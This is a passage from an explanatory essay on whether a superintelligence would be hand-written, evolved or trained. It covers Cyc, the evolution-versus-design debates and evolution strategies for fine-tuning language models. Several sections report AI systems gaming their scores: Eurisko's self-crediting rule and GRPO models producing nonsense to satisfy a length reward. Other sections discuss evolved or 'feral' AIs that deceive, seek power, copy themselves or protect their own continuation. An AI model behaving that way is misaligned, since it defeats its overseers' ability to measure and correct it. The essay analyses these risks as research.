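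Yudkowsky conceded that blind search sometimes beats people, since a billion random mutations can defeat a few dozen rounds of human design. But he didn't think there had ever been a fair contest, because nobody has the patience for a billion rounds of human improvement. If somebody did, he was sure the humans would win easily. His own 1998 plan included small evolving processes to supply the system's intuitions or help it form abstract symbols. They had to be small so that the populations could be large. By 2001 he thought directed evolution was a tool for "infant AIs" that couldn't yet think well enough to do better, and he found it hard to imagine a mature AI using it on anything bigger than a sorting routine.

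Dan Fabulich, another subscriber to the list, objected that blind search would take too long. In May 2000 someone had proposed looking for the smallest possible machine that could learn everything it needed, with no knowledge built in by people. Fabulich answered that this would produce a useful program "given millions of years and plenty of trials", or if the searchers could get instant feedback on how good each learning system was. He said anyone who wanted results sooner should do it Yudkowsky's way. He didn't mention evolution by name, but his objection applies to any search that has to run each candidate for a long time before scoring it. His exception became important because later researchers found ways to give learning systems very fast and detailed feedback.

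### Cyc and the record of hand-written minds

The largest attempt to build general intelligence by writing it down is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Lenat was already known for Eurisko, a program that could apply its rules of thumb to one another and so improve its own ways of improving things. Yudkowsky regarded Eurisko as the forerunner of seed AI. According to Hanson, Lenat instead concluded from it that researchers had already found most of the big ideas, and that progress now depended on collecting a great many small pieces of knowledge.

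Cyc was meant to hold the knowledge that encyclopaedias leave out because everyone has it. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives the examples that an apple falls if you let go of it and that an apple is not bigger than a person. Lenat expected that once people had entered enough of these facts, Cyc would start to learn for itself by reading ordinary text and running its own scientific experiments, according to the essay by Yuxi Liu quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025). So Cyc was also meant to start as a hand-written system and then take over its own development, though only by collecting knowledge, not by redesigning its own mind.

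In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice that. Lenat (1995) reports in *CYC* that the project had by then used about 100 person-years. It had produced a scheme of roughly 100,000 general concepts, with about a million common-sense statements written by hand and millions more that the software had inferred from them. Liu, in *Cyc*, gives final figures of 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million over forty years. Lenat's upper estimate of the labour was therefore quite good, but Cyc ended up with at least sixty times as many rules as he had thought necessary, and still didn't begin to learn on its own in the way he had predicted.

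Liu finds no evidence that Cyc ever had general intelligence, and adds that the secrecy of Lenat's company, Cycorp, made matters worse. More sympathetic writers don't report a breakthrough either. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, credits Lenat with being the first to try really hard to make symbolic AI work, but notes that many who know of the project consider it a failure. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment", though Wolfram never managed to use it himself. Although commercial use wasn't the project's goal, Cyc did have some, and by 2016 its makers were presenting it as ready for business, which is a respectable result for a knowledge base.

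Yudkowsky had already dismissed Cyc in 1998, so its failure doesn't count directly against his own design. He thought Lenat had built on the wrong level. In his 2002 paper he imagined researchers who don't know how addition works and try to build a calculator by listing individual sums, such as 21 + 16 = 37. To cover the numbers a 32-bit processor handles, they would need about 18 billion billion entries. Someone who understood addition could replace the table with a short procedure. Yudkowsky suspected that people likewise produce most of their common sense when they need it, by picturing a situation, so no list of conclusions would be long enough. He admitted that the analogy was somewhat unfair and didn't prove that AI researchers had made this mistake.

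If Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, a hand-written mind would need the procedure instead of the table, and nobody has managed to write that procedure. His paper describes what the parts of a mind should do but contains no working versions of them, and he said he still had to find funding to build one. He also conceded that every attempt at general AI so far had failed, and that some barrier might prevent any amount of human design from specifying a thinking system, even though 750 megabytes of DNA can.

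No hand-written general system has worked in the years since. People have written excellent programs for particular tasks, including Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but Deep Blue's methods don't carry over to other kinds of problem. The general-purpose systems of 2026 all depend on trained networks. This is a poor record for explicit design, but it doesn't prove that explicit design can't work. Cyc tested one theory of what to write down, at great expense, and few people tested any other theory on a similar scale.

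### The goals of an evolved mind

Another argument was that people shouldn't evolve a superintelligence even if they could, because selection might give it goals that nobody wanted. Even Leitl agreed. On 25 September 2000, Leitl (2000) wrote that Yudkowsky was probably avoiding evolutionary algorithms because their products were "extremely unlikely to be friendly", and that he was right to be suspicious. When another subscriber, J. R. Molloy, asked three days later how to keep AIs friendly, Leitl said he knew of no way. He thought the only thing that might work was to delay building AIs that use evolutionary algorithms until there were "mature uploads" (human minds running on computers), which might be able to keep up.

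Leitl, the list's chief advocate of evolving a mind, expected an evolved AI to compete with people for resources and win easily. He thought it would gain nothing by trading with them, since it would have a better use for the atoms in their bodies. He wanted people to delay, and on 2 October he asked the Singularity Institute to re-examine its project, especially if it decided to use evolutionary algorithms in the seed. Brian Atkins, the institute's director, replied that it should be the least of his worries, since it had "no plans at this point" to use evolutionary techniques.

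Evolution doesn't always produce the same motives. Yudkowsky considered an AI that somebody copies, mutates blindly and selects for skill at chess. He thought that with enough computing power this might produce a superintelligence, but not necessarily one that feared death. Because its pawns are constantly under threat and its own program never is, it would evolve an instinct to protect pawns but not its own memory. Selection would also discard any feature that didn't help it win at chess, including any concern for people that the programmers had originally put in. He thought the result would probably not be "Friendly", his term for an AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them, but he couldn't say what it would be instead.

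On this view, humans are selfish because selection, for most of our history, favoured individuals who looked after themselves and their relatives. Yudkowsky argued that a designed mind wouldn't have to suppress selfish feelings, because nobody would have put them there. This leaves out a reason that even a hand-designed system could behave similarly. A system with almost any goal has some reason to keep itself running and to gather resources, since both help it achieve the goal.

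Leitl had a different reason to doubt that design would help. He warned that if a program keeps rewriting pieces of itself, Darwin will try to come in "through every back door". This had already happened on a small scale in Eurisko, which scored each of its rules by how much the rule had contributed. One rule soon reached nearly the highest possible score. Lenat's team eventually found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable discovery, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Nobody had intended this, but the program kept whatever scored well, and the rule raised its score by altering the record. Lenat fixed the problem by putting some of the code where the rest of the program couldn't change it.

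Yudkowsky thought that this fix would do for an early AI but not for a mature one, which would have to understand for itself why such a change was bad. He also proposed testing the AI before the final stage of self-improvement. He told Leitl that the programmers would have plenty of chances to watch how it interpreted its goals, and would want to see it keep those goals through at least one major change in its own thinking. Molloy suggested removing unfriendly prototypes along the way, as a breeder would. Leitl replied that only the first AI to enter a runaway cycle of self-improvement would count, and asked why that one should stay friendly. If Leitl was right about the runaway, his objection applies to Yudkowsky's tests as much as to Molloy's culling.

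Two decades later, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) extended the argument beyond the laboratory. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argued that natural selection acts on any systems that vary and compete. On this view, companies and armies will adopt the AIs that give them an advantage, and developers will copy features of the successful ones, so over time the AIs that spread most will be those that automate human roles, deceive others and gain power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's paper, calls a trait "selfish" if it expands the influence of AIs at the expense of humans. An AI that puts many people out of work therefore counts as selfish even if it has no concept of a person.

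This argument applies even if no one uses an evolutionary algorithm. A seed AI written entirely by hand would face the same market as an evolved one, so if Hendrycks is right, choosing design over evolution offers much less protection than Yudkowsky hoped.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, answer that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. In the minimal sense, it occurs whenever individuals vary, some variants reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI products may well meet those conditions, but so does dog breeding, which has produced many meek and obedient animals. Selection usually produces selfishness only when it is blind, meaning that no one chooses which individuals reproduce. AI development is far less Darwinian than blind selection. Engineers make large planned changes rather than small random ones, and they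 borrow ideas from unrelated systems. Above all, they decide which systems to copy and release, and Boudry and Friederich note that GPT-4 did not bring about its own successor by competing in the wild.

They call such systems domesticated, but that doesn't mean they are safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for killing. Breeders can also select only against traits they notice. Boudry and Friederich consider that an AI might hide its selfishness to survive selection, and reply that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. That is a fair objection to Hendrycks's theory of where selfish goals come from, but it is less reassuring to a developer, who has to worry about such an AI however it acquired its goals. Eurisko's rule misled its makers for a while without having any goals, because it could change its own score.

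Boudry and Friederich do accept Hendrycks's warning about AIs that "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for money and computing time. Selection among those AIs could favour the traits he fears, whether people originally wrote, trained or bred the AIs. An AI that deliberately redesigned itself would be different, because it would plan the changes itself. Its later versions would depend heavily on its starting goals, which a seed AI would get from its programmers.

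## The case that it is trained, neither written nor evolved

The strongest AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks. People wrote the code that trains them, but gradient descent found their weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine how a network behaves. This is neither explicit design nor the kind of evolution that Leitl had in mind in the mailing-list debate. If a superintelligence is developed the same way, people will have written a small part of it and training will have produced the rest.

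A language model learns mostly by predicting text. It reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. The training code compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, and gradient descent shifts all the weights slightly so that the error would have been smaller. Developers call this stage pretraining, and it covers an enormous amount of text. They then fine-tune the network for particular jobs, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, gets a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, describe current methods for this later stage as "exclusively gradient-based", although they were testing a possible exception. (LLMs are large language models.)

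People still do a good deal of designing. Clune's 2019 list of hand-made building blocks includes attention, which lets a network draw on any part of the text it has read, and Adam, a refined version of gradient descent. Today's language models generally use both. But these parts are general-purpose. They contain no facts about apples or people, and there are far fewer of them than there were rules in Cyc. Of the forecasts from the 1990s, Bostrom's idea of a learning rule that fits on the back of an envelope probably comes closest, though he thought a genetic algorithm might work equally well.

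### What the bitter lesson supports

The computer scientist Sutton (2019) made the best-known argument for methods of this kind in *The Bitter Lesson*. He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation are ultimately the most effective, "and by a large margin", because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if the amount available were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But over slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and a method that can use it does better. In chess, one of Sutton's examples, Deep Blue relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of most computer-chess researchers, who had tried to build in a human understanding of the game.

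Sutton objects to building in what people know of a subject. His objection counts most heavily against Cyc, and also against Yudkowsky's plan, to the extent that people had to work out the parts of a mind themselves. It doesn't count against written programs in general, since people wrote Deep Blue, including its search procedure, and a short hand-written rule for learning fits Sutton's advice well.

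Clune cites the essay in favour of AI-generating algorithms, because they would need extraordinary amounts of computation by 2019 standards but could easily use it once it arrived. That's fair, but gradient descent can use it too. The essay ranks general methods above knowledge-heavy ones but doesn't rank the general methods against each other. To do that, we need to know how much each can achieve with a given amount of computation. At the rate of growth that Yudkowsky assumed, a method that needs a billion times as much computation as its rival becomes feasible 45 years later.

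### How backpropagation finds the slopes

Gradient descent requires a slope for each weight, which is how much the error would change if that weight went up a little. Backpropagation calculates all the slopes, and a network with two weights is enough to show how.

Suppose the network multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then multiplies the result by $w_2$. With an input of 2, $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = 0.5$, the intermediate value is 6 and the output is 3. The right answer is 5, so the error, which is the squared difference, is 4. Backpropagation starts at the end, with the slope of the error with respect to the output, which is $2 \times (3 - 5) = -4$. The output is $w_2$ times 6, so the slope for $w_2$ is $-4 \times 6 = -24$. The intermediate value is multiplied by $w_2$ to give the output, so its slope is $-4 \times 0.5 = -2$. The input is 2, so the slope for $w_1$ is $-2 \times 2 = -4$. Both weights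 have negative slopes, so raising either would reduce the error, and a tiny increase in $w_2$ would reduce it about six times as much as the same increase in $w_1$.

Each step of backpropagation reuses the result of the one before it, which limits the computation needed even in very large networks. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) estimates that leaving out backpropagation saves about two thirds of the computation. Calculating every slope therefore takes about as much computation as running the network two more times, whether it has a thousand weights or a billion. Nudging one weight at a time and measuring the error again would instead take a billion extra runs for a billion weights.

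Backpropagation avoids the limit Turing saw in teaching by reward and punishment because it uses information from inside the network being taught. It also traces weaknesses to their causes, as he hoped an experimenter would, and does so for every weight at once. However, it can only estimate the effects of small changes.

### A billion weights and one score

Evolution strategies can train the same network without looking inside it. The program makes copies of the network, adds random noise to every weight in each copy, scores the copies, and combines the results into an estimate of the gradient, which is the full list of slopes. The version that Salimans and colleagues used is

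$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of the network's $d$ weights and $n$ is the number of noisy copies. The noise for copy $i$ is $\epsilon_i$, a list of $d$ random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\sigma$ sets how large the noise is. The score is $F$, and the estimate is $\hat g$. The program then adds $\alpha \hat g$ to the weights, where $\alpha$ is a step size that the user chooses.

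The update adds each copy's noise to the weights in proportion to that copy's score. Programs usually adjust the scores first so that the noise from below-average copies is subtracted instead. With enough copies, the accidental parts of the noise cancel out, and the remaining change moves the weights in a direction that raises the average score of all the noisy networks around the current one.

The difficulty is how many copies are enough. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, work out the error exactly for the case where the score changes in a straight line over the range of the noise and the program tries each random direction both forwards and backwards. With $n$ directions, the expected squared error is

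$$\frac{d+1}{n}\,\lVert g\rVert^2$$

where $g$ is the true gradient and $\lVert g\rVert$ is its length. For a network with a billion weights and a single random direction, the squared error is about a billion times the squared length of the gradient, so the error is typically some 31,600 times as long as the thing it is supposed to measure. Thirty directions reduce this to about 5,800 times. Getting the error down to the length of the gradient itself takes a billion directions, or two billion runs of the network. Backpropagation gives the exact slopes for the cost of about three runs.

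In a space with a billion dimensions, a random direction is typically about two thousandths of a degree from perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance, including the useful one, so nearly all of each random change is irrelevant to the task. For this reason, *Hyper-ES* (2026) calls the direct use of evolution strategies on language models "ineffective and unstable" and proposes searching only within a small space built from directions that reduce the loss.

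Kaya and Hashemi also ran a small test on blocks of 256 weights inside a language model. With 8,192 random directions, the estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with the gradient from backpropagation, where 1 means they point the same way. This agrees with the formula, but reaching that similarity took 32 directions per weight. At that rate, a billion weights would need 32 billion directions.

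### When random trials are good enough

An exact gradient isn't always available or necessary. Backpropagation needs a chain of calculations from the weights to the score, with a slope at every step. A game, a laboratory test or a program that either passes or crashes doesn't provide that chain. Evolution strategies need only the score, so they work in these cases too. They can also train networks whose weights are whole numbers, which can't change by the small amounts a slope describes.

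In reinforcement learning, backpropagation loses much of its advantage because it can't pass through the environment that gives the score. The usual gradient methods let the network choose its actions partly at random, then make the choices that preceded high scores more likely. The resulting gradient estimate is also noisy, and Salimans and colleagues calculate that its variance grows nearly in proportion to the number of actions in an episode, unless the method discounts distant rewards or learns to predict them. Evolution strategies perturb the weights once per episode, so long episodes don't cause the same problem.

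Evolution strategies are also easy to spread over many machines. In ordinary distributed training, the machines exchange gradients, which contain one number per weight. Salimans and colleagues gave every machine the random seeds of all the others, so each could recreate the others' noise and needed to send only its score.

Their most important reply concerns the number of weights. They accept that for general problems without smooth slopes, the required number of steps grows linearly with the number of weights, but they argue that the difficulty depends on how many directions affect the score. Suppose a model predicts a quantity from a list of inputs, and someone doubles the number of weights by entering every input twice. The problem is no harder, and evolution strategies will behave exactly as before if the user halves the noise and the step size. Similarly, if only 100 directions in a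 billion-weight network affect the score, about 100 random directions are enough to make the error within those 100 as small as the gradient. The estimate will still be far off in all the other directions, but that doesn't affect the score.

Salimans and colleagues tested evolution strategies at OpenAI in 2017. Teaching a simulated humanoid to walk took about 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores, about as long as with reinforcement learning, and ten minutes on 1,440 cores. On 51 Atari games, an hour of training per game on 720 processors gave better final scores than a day of A3C, a leading gradient method, on 23 games and worse on 28. Evolution strategies needed three to ten times as much play to match A3C on most games, but about a third of the computation for the same amount of play. At first, the noisy networks tended to repeat one action in some games whatever was on the screen,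 until the group added a normalisation step that made them more sensitive to small changes in the image.

These were good results for their time, and they made evolution strategies a serious option for reinforcement learning. But we can't infer much from them about building large models from scratch, because the robot controllers had only two hidden layers of 64 units each, and the gradient methods used for comparison also relied on noisy estimates.

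### Evolution strategies on language models

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, September 2025) reports what it describes as the first successful use of evolution strategies to fine-tune all the weights of large language models. An earlier method, MeZO, tested a single random direction at each step to save memory, but according to the paper it did no better than other methods. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models, with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights, using a population of only 30. Earlier researchers had generally assumed that populations had to number in the thousands, even for much smaller networks.

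Qiu and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. They compared evolution strategies with two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, and backpropagation changes the weights to make the answers that beat the group's average more likely. Evolution strategies beat both methods on all seven models. They raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points on average, against 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for the better version of GRPO, even though the researchers tuned the reinforcement learning settings separately for each model.

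In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for giving short answers. Models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of nonsense symbols, unless training included a large enough penalty for moving away from the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies didn't do this. Qiu and colleagues suggest that such a trick is fragile, so it scores badly once noise disturbs the weights.

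They also suggest that evolution strategies "may be a necessary ingredient for superintelligence", because the method doesn't need people to guide each step of a solution. This argument is weak, because the reinforcement learning methods in their Countdown experiments used gradients and also learned from the final outcome alone.

Abdi and colleagues, at Berkeley, repeated the comparison on two of the smaller models and added three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO came out ahead in seven of the eight comparisons. The gap was usually at most about four percentage points, but on Countdown with Llama it was 22. The two groups' Countdown results look very different:

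| Model and study | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Qiu and colleagues | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Abdi and colleagues | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Qiu and colleagues | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Abdi and colleagues | 37.6% | 15.2% |

For Llama, the result with evolution strategies hardly changed, while GRPO did more than twice as well as before. Much of the original advantage of evolution strategies therefore seems to have come from a weak baseline. Abdi and colleagues mention differences in the GRPO software, the settings and the accuracy measurement as possible causes.

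A later comparison favored evolution strategies. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-weight model on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. After 300 steps, evolution strategies beat GRPO on all four, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. So the two methods are close on tasks like these, and which one wins depends on the model, the settings and how carefully researchers have tuned the competing method.

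Evolution strategies and GRPO differ more in how they affect the model's other abilities. When Abdi and colleagues kept training on Countdown with evolution strategies, the model almost stopped improving at Countdown after 200 steps, but its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by roughly 10% from its best level. GRPO caused no such decline. Hoy and colleagues trained on their four tasks in sequence, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies but rose slightly with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, however, evolution strategies did better than GRPO. Hoy and colleagues also had to limit evolution strategies to 100 steps per task, because with 300 the model got much worse at the earlier tasks.

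*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that evolution strategies have an advantage in coverage, which is roughly the range of problems a model can solve at least once in several attempts. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) also presents them as a way to improve coverage. Such a method could be useful even if the model's first answers are no better.

### EGGROLL and training from scratch

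The other obstacle is practical. A language model stores most of its weights in large matrices, and ordinary evolution strategies need a separate random number for every entry in every copy. Moving all those numbers around takes more time than the arithmetic. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, introduced a method called EGGROLL that builds each noise matrix from much smaller ones:

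$$E = \frac{1}{\sqrt r}\,A B^{\top}$$

For a weight matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $A$ is a random matrix of size $m \times r$ and $B$ is one of size $n \times r$. The rank $r$ can be as low as 1, in which case a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 8,192 random numbers per copy instead of 16.8 million. All the copies can also share the main multiplication. Sarkar and colleagues report a hundredfold increase in training speed for billion-weight models with large populations. The noise in each copy has rank at most $r$, but the final update combines the noise from many copies, so its rank can be higher.

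Kaya and Hashemi found that this shortcut loses little accuracy. At a width of 4,096, noise of rank 1 increases the variance of the estimate by only 0.098%. They also constructed an artificial case in which EGGROLL moves away from the best solution, but it requires a score that curves sharply over the range of the noise. The shortcut reduces the computation needed for each trial but does not change the $d + 1$ in the formula.

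Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a language model from scratch, which is a much harder test than fine-tuning. The model was a small recurrent network with six layers and weights stored as 8-bit whole numbers. It predicted text one character at a time. They tried population sizes from 2 to 1,048,576. Their best test error was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer (the usual design for language models) of the same depth and width that they trained with plain gradient descent. Both methods used the same amount of data at each step, but training with the largest population took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as training the transformer.

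This shows that evolution strategies can pretrain a language model, but that doing so takes a lot of computation even for a model far too small to be useful. The comparison involves two different architectures, and the baseline was plain gradient descent, not a refined version such as Adam. Sarkar and colleagues see a possible use for the method where data is scarce and computation is plentiful.

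EGGROLL did better at fine-tuning. With the same hardware and time, a 1.5-billion-weight model reached 35% on Countdown with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO. Sarkar and colleagues used a recurrent design called RWKV, which leaves more memory free for large populations than a transformer does. On transformers, the two methods performed about equally well. They also trained a 14-billion-weight model with EGGROLL for 12 hours on 32 GPUs. Its accuracy on AIME, a school mathematics competition, rose from 13% to 30% on the 2024 problems and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 problems. They had no GRPO result for this model because GRPO would have needed too much memory.

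Kaya and Hashemi have since made EGGROLL more efficient. Their version, LOO-ROLL, tests each random direction once instead of twice and compares its score with the average score of the others. In about 29 hours, LOO-ROLL made 523 updates to a 14-billion-weight model, while EGGROLL made 200. The model's accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems was 52.8% with LOO-ROLL and 44.7% with EGGROLL. They compared LOO-ROLL only with EGGROLL, so their results don't show whether it would beat a gradient method.

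### Why thirty trials can be enough

Thirty trials for billions of weights seems to contradict the calculation above, but the estimates really are as bad as the formula predicts. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculate that in a 7-billion-weight model with a population of 30, each update moves about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one. The model improves anyway because most of the irrelevant movement does no harm to the score. In a simplified form of their model, which assumes small noise and exact scores, the expected gain from one update is

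$$\alpha \lVert g\rVert - \frac{\alpha^2}{2n}\,\mathrm{tr}(Q)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average distance the update moves along the gradient, and $\mathrm{tr}(Q)$ is the downward curvature of the score, summed over all directions. The number of trials $n$ affects only the second term, which is the drop in score caused by random movement. If the score is nearly flat in most directions, a few trials make this drop negligible and more trials hardly help. In the experiments, the gain per update levelled off at about 30 trials.

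The random movement adds up. Hoy and colleagues predict that after $T$ updates the weights will have drifted a distance of about $\alpha\sqrt{dT/n}$, as in a random walk. For their model, with about 4 billion weights, a step size of 0.00075, 30 trials and 100 updates, this gives 87. They measured 87.3, compared with 1.0 for GRPO. Movement in a direction that has no effect on Countdown may well affect general knowledge, which probably explains much of the forgetting.

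The required population also depends on the score. Cho and Han (2026) point out in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* that some groups succeeded with a single random direction while others needed about 30. The single direction worked with a score that measures how much probability the model gives to the right text, which changes with almost any change in the weights. If the score only counts right and wrong answers, two copies can easily get the same total, and comparing them then doesn't show which one has better weights.

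All of these fine-tuning experiments start from a network that gradient descent has already trained on a vast amount of text. Many small changes to such a network's weights seem to make it better at a given task, which may not be true of a network with random weights. In the pretraining experiment, a population of two did much worse than the larger ones. The fine-tuning results offer some encouragement to people who want to evolve a superintelligence, but gradient descent had already produced most of the networks' ability.

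### Is gradient descent a kind of evolution?

People sometimes describe gradient training as a kind of evolution, and this view has some mathematical support. Sarkar and colleagues prove that as the number of weights $d$ grows, the average update from evolution strategies approaches the ordinary gradient, if the score is smooth near the current weights and the noise shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt d$. The result concerns the average over unlimited trials, so it doesn't show how many trials a real program would need.

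Both evolution and gradient descent also build complicated machinery through many small changes, without a plan and without anyone understanding the result. Both can get stuck where no small change helps. Both improve whatever the score measures, even when people wanted something else, as with GRPO's nonsense symbols and the rule that cheated in Eurisko. The worry that evolution would give a superintelligence unwanted goals therefore applies to gradient descent as well.

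Gradient descent differs from evolution in how it finds changes. Evolution tries variants and keeps the ones that do well, so it has to try the ones that fail too. Gradient descent calculates how to change a network's weights before changing them. It normally works on one network, with no population in which different solutions could survive side by side or combine. It can also adjust only existing weights, whereas a mutation can add a new part.

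Modern evolution strategies have become less like evolution. Dailey and colleagues found that a network kept improving through long stretches of training in which all 30 of its noisy copies scored worse than it did. The algorithm in the twenty-bit example would have rejected every copy and made no progress. Evolution strategies don't need any copy to survive, because they use only the differences between the scores to decide which way to move the original. When Dailey and colleagues followed only the best copy's direction, the network still improved, but clearly less. They regard the method as different from both gradient descent and the rest of evolutionary computation.

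Backpropagation can't improve the code that people write, including the training code, because an instruction can't be changed by a thousandth the way a weight can, which leaves no slope to calculate. Anyone who wants to improve a program automatically has to make a whole change and see whether the program still works.

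## What random changes do to a program

Selection can only keep changes that mutation happens to produce. Leitl thought that a random change to ordinary machine code usually breaks it. Researchers have since measured how often this happens, and real programs break less often than he supposed. But evolution also needs changes that improve the program.

People usually picture the search as a fitness landscape. *The Road to VEGAS* (2012) defines one as a set of possible solutions, a rule for which of them are neighbours, and a score for each, pictured as its height. For code, two programs are neighbours if a single edit turns one into the other, and the height might be the number of tests a program passes. A local optimum is a program that no single edit improves, even if much better programs exist further away.

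*Deceptiveness and Neutrality* (2009) compares two ways biologists have pictured evolution. Sewall Wright imagined a population climbing a mountainous landscape and getting stuck on one of the lower peaks. Motoo Kimura held that nearly all mutations are either harmless or lethal, so a population wanders over level ground for a long time without gaining anything, then improves quickly when it reaches a spot with a better neighbour. Both can happen in software. According to *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026), how easily a population finds the high ground depends on which solutions are connected as well as on their heights. So a programmer who changes the permitted edits also changes the landscape, even if every program keeps its old score.

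### Three edits that only work together

Suppose 10,000 different single edits to a faulty program are possible, and repairing it takes three particular ones. One creates a counter, another increases it each time a loop runs, and the third checks it before the program gives its answer.

A counter that nothing reads doesn't help the program pass any more tests. The score stays the same until all three edits are in place, so a random search has to find them together. There are a trillion ways (10,000³) to pick three edits in sequence. If the order doesn't matter, six of those sequences work, so the search needs about 167 billion tries on average. At one test per second, that takes about 5,300 years, and a fourth necessary edit would make it 2,500 times longer. If each edit raised the score by itself, the search would need about 3,300 tries to hit one of the three, 5,000 to hit one of the remaining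 two, and 10,000 to hit the last. Those roughly 18,000 tests would take five hours.

A programmer who understands the fault makes all three edits at once, which is the advantage Yudkowsky claimed for designers. Finer scoring can help evolution, but tests are a coarse measure. A suite of ten tests allows only eleven scores, so a huge number of different programs get the same score.

### Bloat

Evolved programs also tend to bloat. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) quotes a standard definition of bloat as "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness".

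One explanation is that useless code protects the useful part. If a program has 100 instructions and needs all of them, a mutation that changes one instruction always changes something the program needs. If the program also has 100 instructions that never run, half of all mutations have no effect. Several studies cited in *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) found that changes to evolved programs lower fitness more often than they raise it. The program with the extra instructions will therefore tend to have more working offspring than the shorter one, although both do the same thing.

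*The Struggle for Existence* (2023) describes a test of this idea, using programs in which only the first stretch of code ran. When each program could receive just one mutation, longer programs were fitter. When every instruction had its own chance of mutating, padding no longer drew mutations away from the working part, and the advantage disappeared. Programs may also grow long for reasons other than protection. *Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming* (2013) lists several, including that there are many more long ways than short ways to write the same program.

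Padding absorbs helpful mutations as well as harmful ones, so a bloated population becomes harder to improve. Users can limit padding by preferring the shorter of two equally good programs, or by treating small size as a second goal. Removing all unused code may have a drawback too, because later mutations can sometimes make it useful.

### How many random edits are harmless

In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues measured how often random edits break working software. They made hundreds of copies of each of 22 programs, including the search tool grep and the web server lighttpd, and made one random edit to each copy. Each edit deleted a piece of code, copied it to another place or swapped it with another piece. They edited only code that the tests ran, since changes anywhere else would have passed automatically. On average, 36.8% of the altered programs still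 passed every test, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%.

Weak tests account for some of this. The tests for the larger, everyday programs ran less than 40% of the programs' statements on average, and those programs tolerated the most edits, at 43.7%. But four short sorting programs whose tests ran every instruction still tolerated 26.7%. Schulte and colleagues inspected 35 surviving variants of one sorting program by hand and judged that all of them sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing, ten changed internal values that didn't affect the result, and six did some unnecessary work.

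None of these changes made the program a better sorter. Harmless edits matter because they let a search reach new versions of a program that still work. Schulte and colleagues applied such edits one after another to another sorting program, fewer than 200 lines long in assembly language, and produced 100 versions that were each 250 edits away from the original and still passed the tests.

This improves the odds in the three-edit example if each edit is harmless by itself. A program with 250 harmless edits contains about 2.6 million different sets of three, and one run of the tests checks them all. The chance that it contains the right set is about 1 in 65,000, instead of 1 in 167 billion. This figure is optimistic because it assumes that the other 247 edits don't interfere. It also doesn't apply when the first edit breaks the program until the second is made, as when a programmer changes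 the inputs a function takes and then has to update every place that calls it.

In *Neutrality and Epistasis in Program Space*, Renzullo, Weimer and colleagues (2018) searched for random repairs to small C programs and found pairs of edits that worked together to fix a fault. Such pairs were rare among all possible pairs and made up only 4.63% of the repairs they found, but 62.5% of the distinct repairs. Schulte and colleagues had also planted faults in 11 programs and generated 5,000 harmless variants of each without testing for the fault. In eight of the programs, at least one variant fixed the fault.

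Larger changes are much riskier. Petke, Alexander and colleagues (2023), in *Program Transformation Landscapes for Automated Program Modification Using Gin*, edited ten real Java programs and found that 12–34% of single statement edits passed the tests, but only 2–6% of sequences of five edits did. Even so, if each edit had an independent 34% chance of being harmless, fewer than one sequence in 200 would pass. Petke and colleagues still concluded that further progress would need edits that are modelled on what human programmers do and aimed at specific faults or improvements.

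### Improving programs that already work

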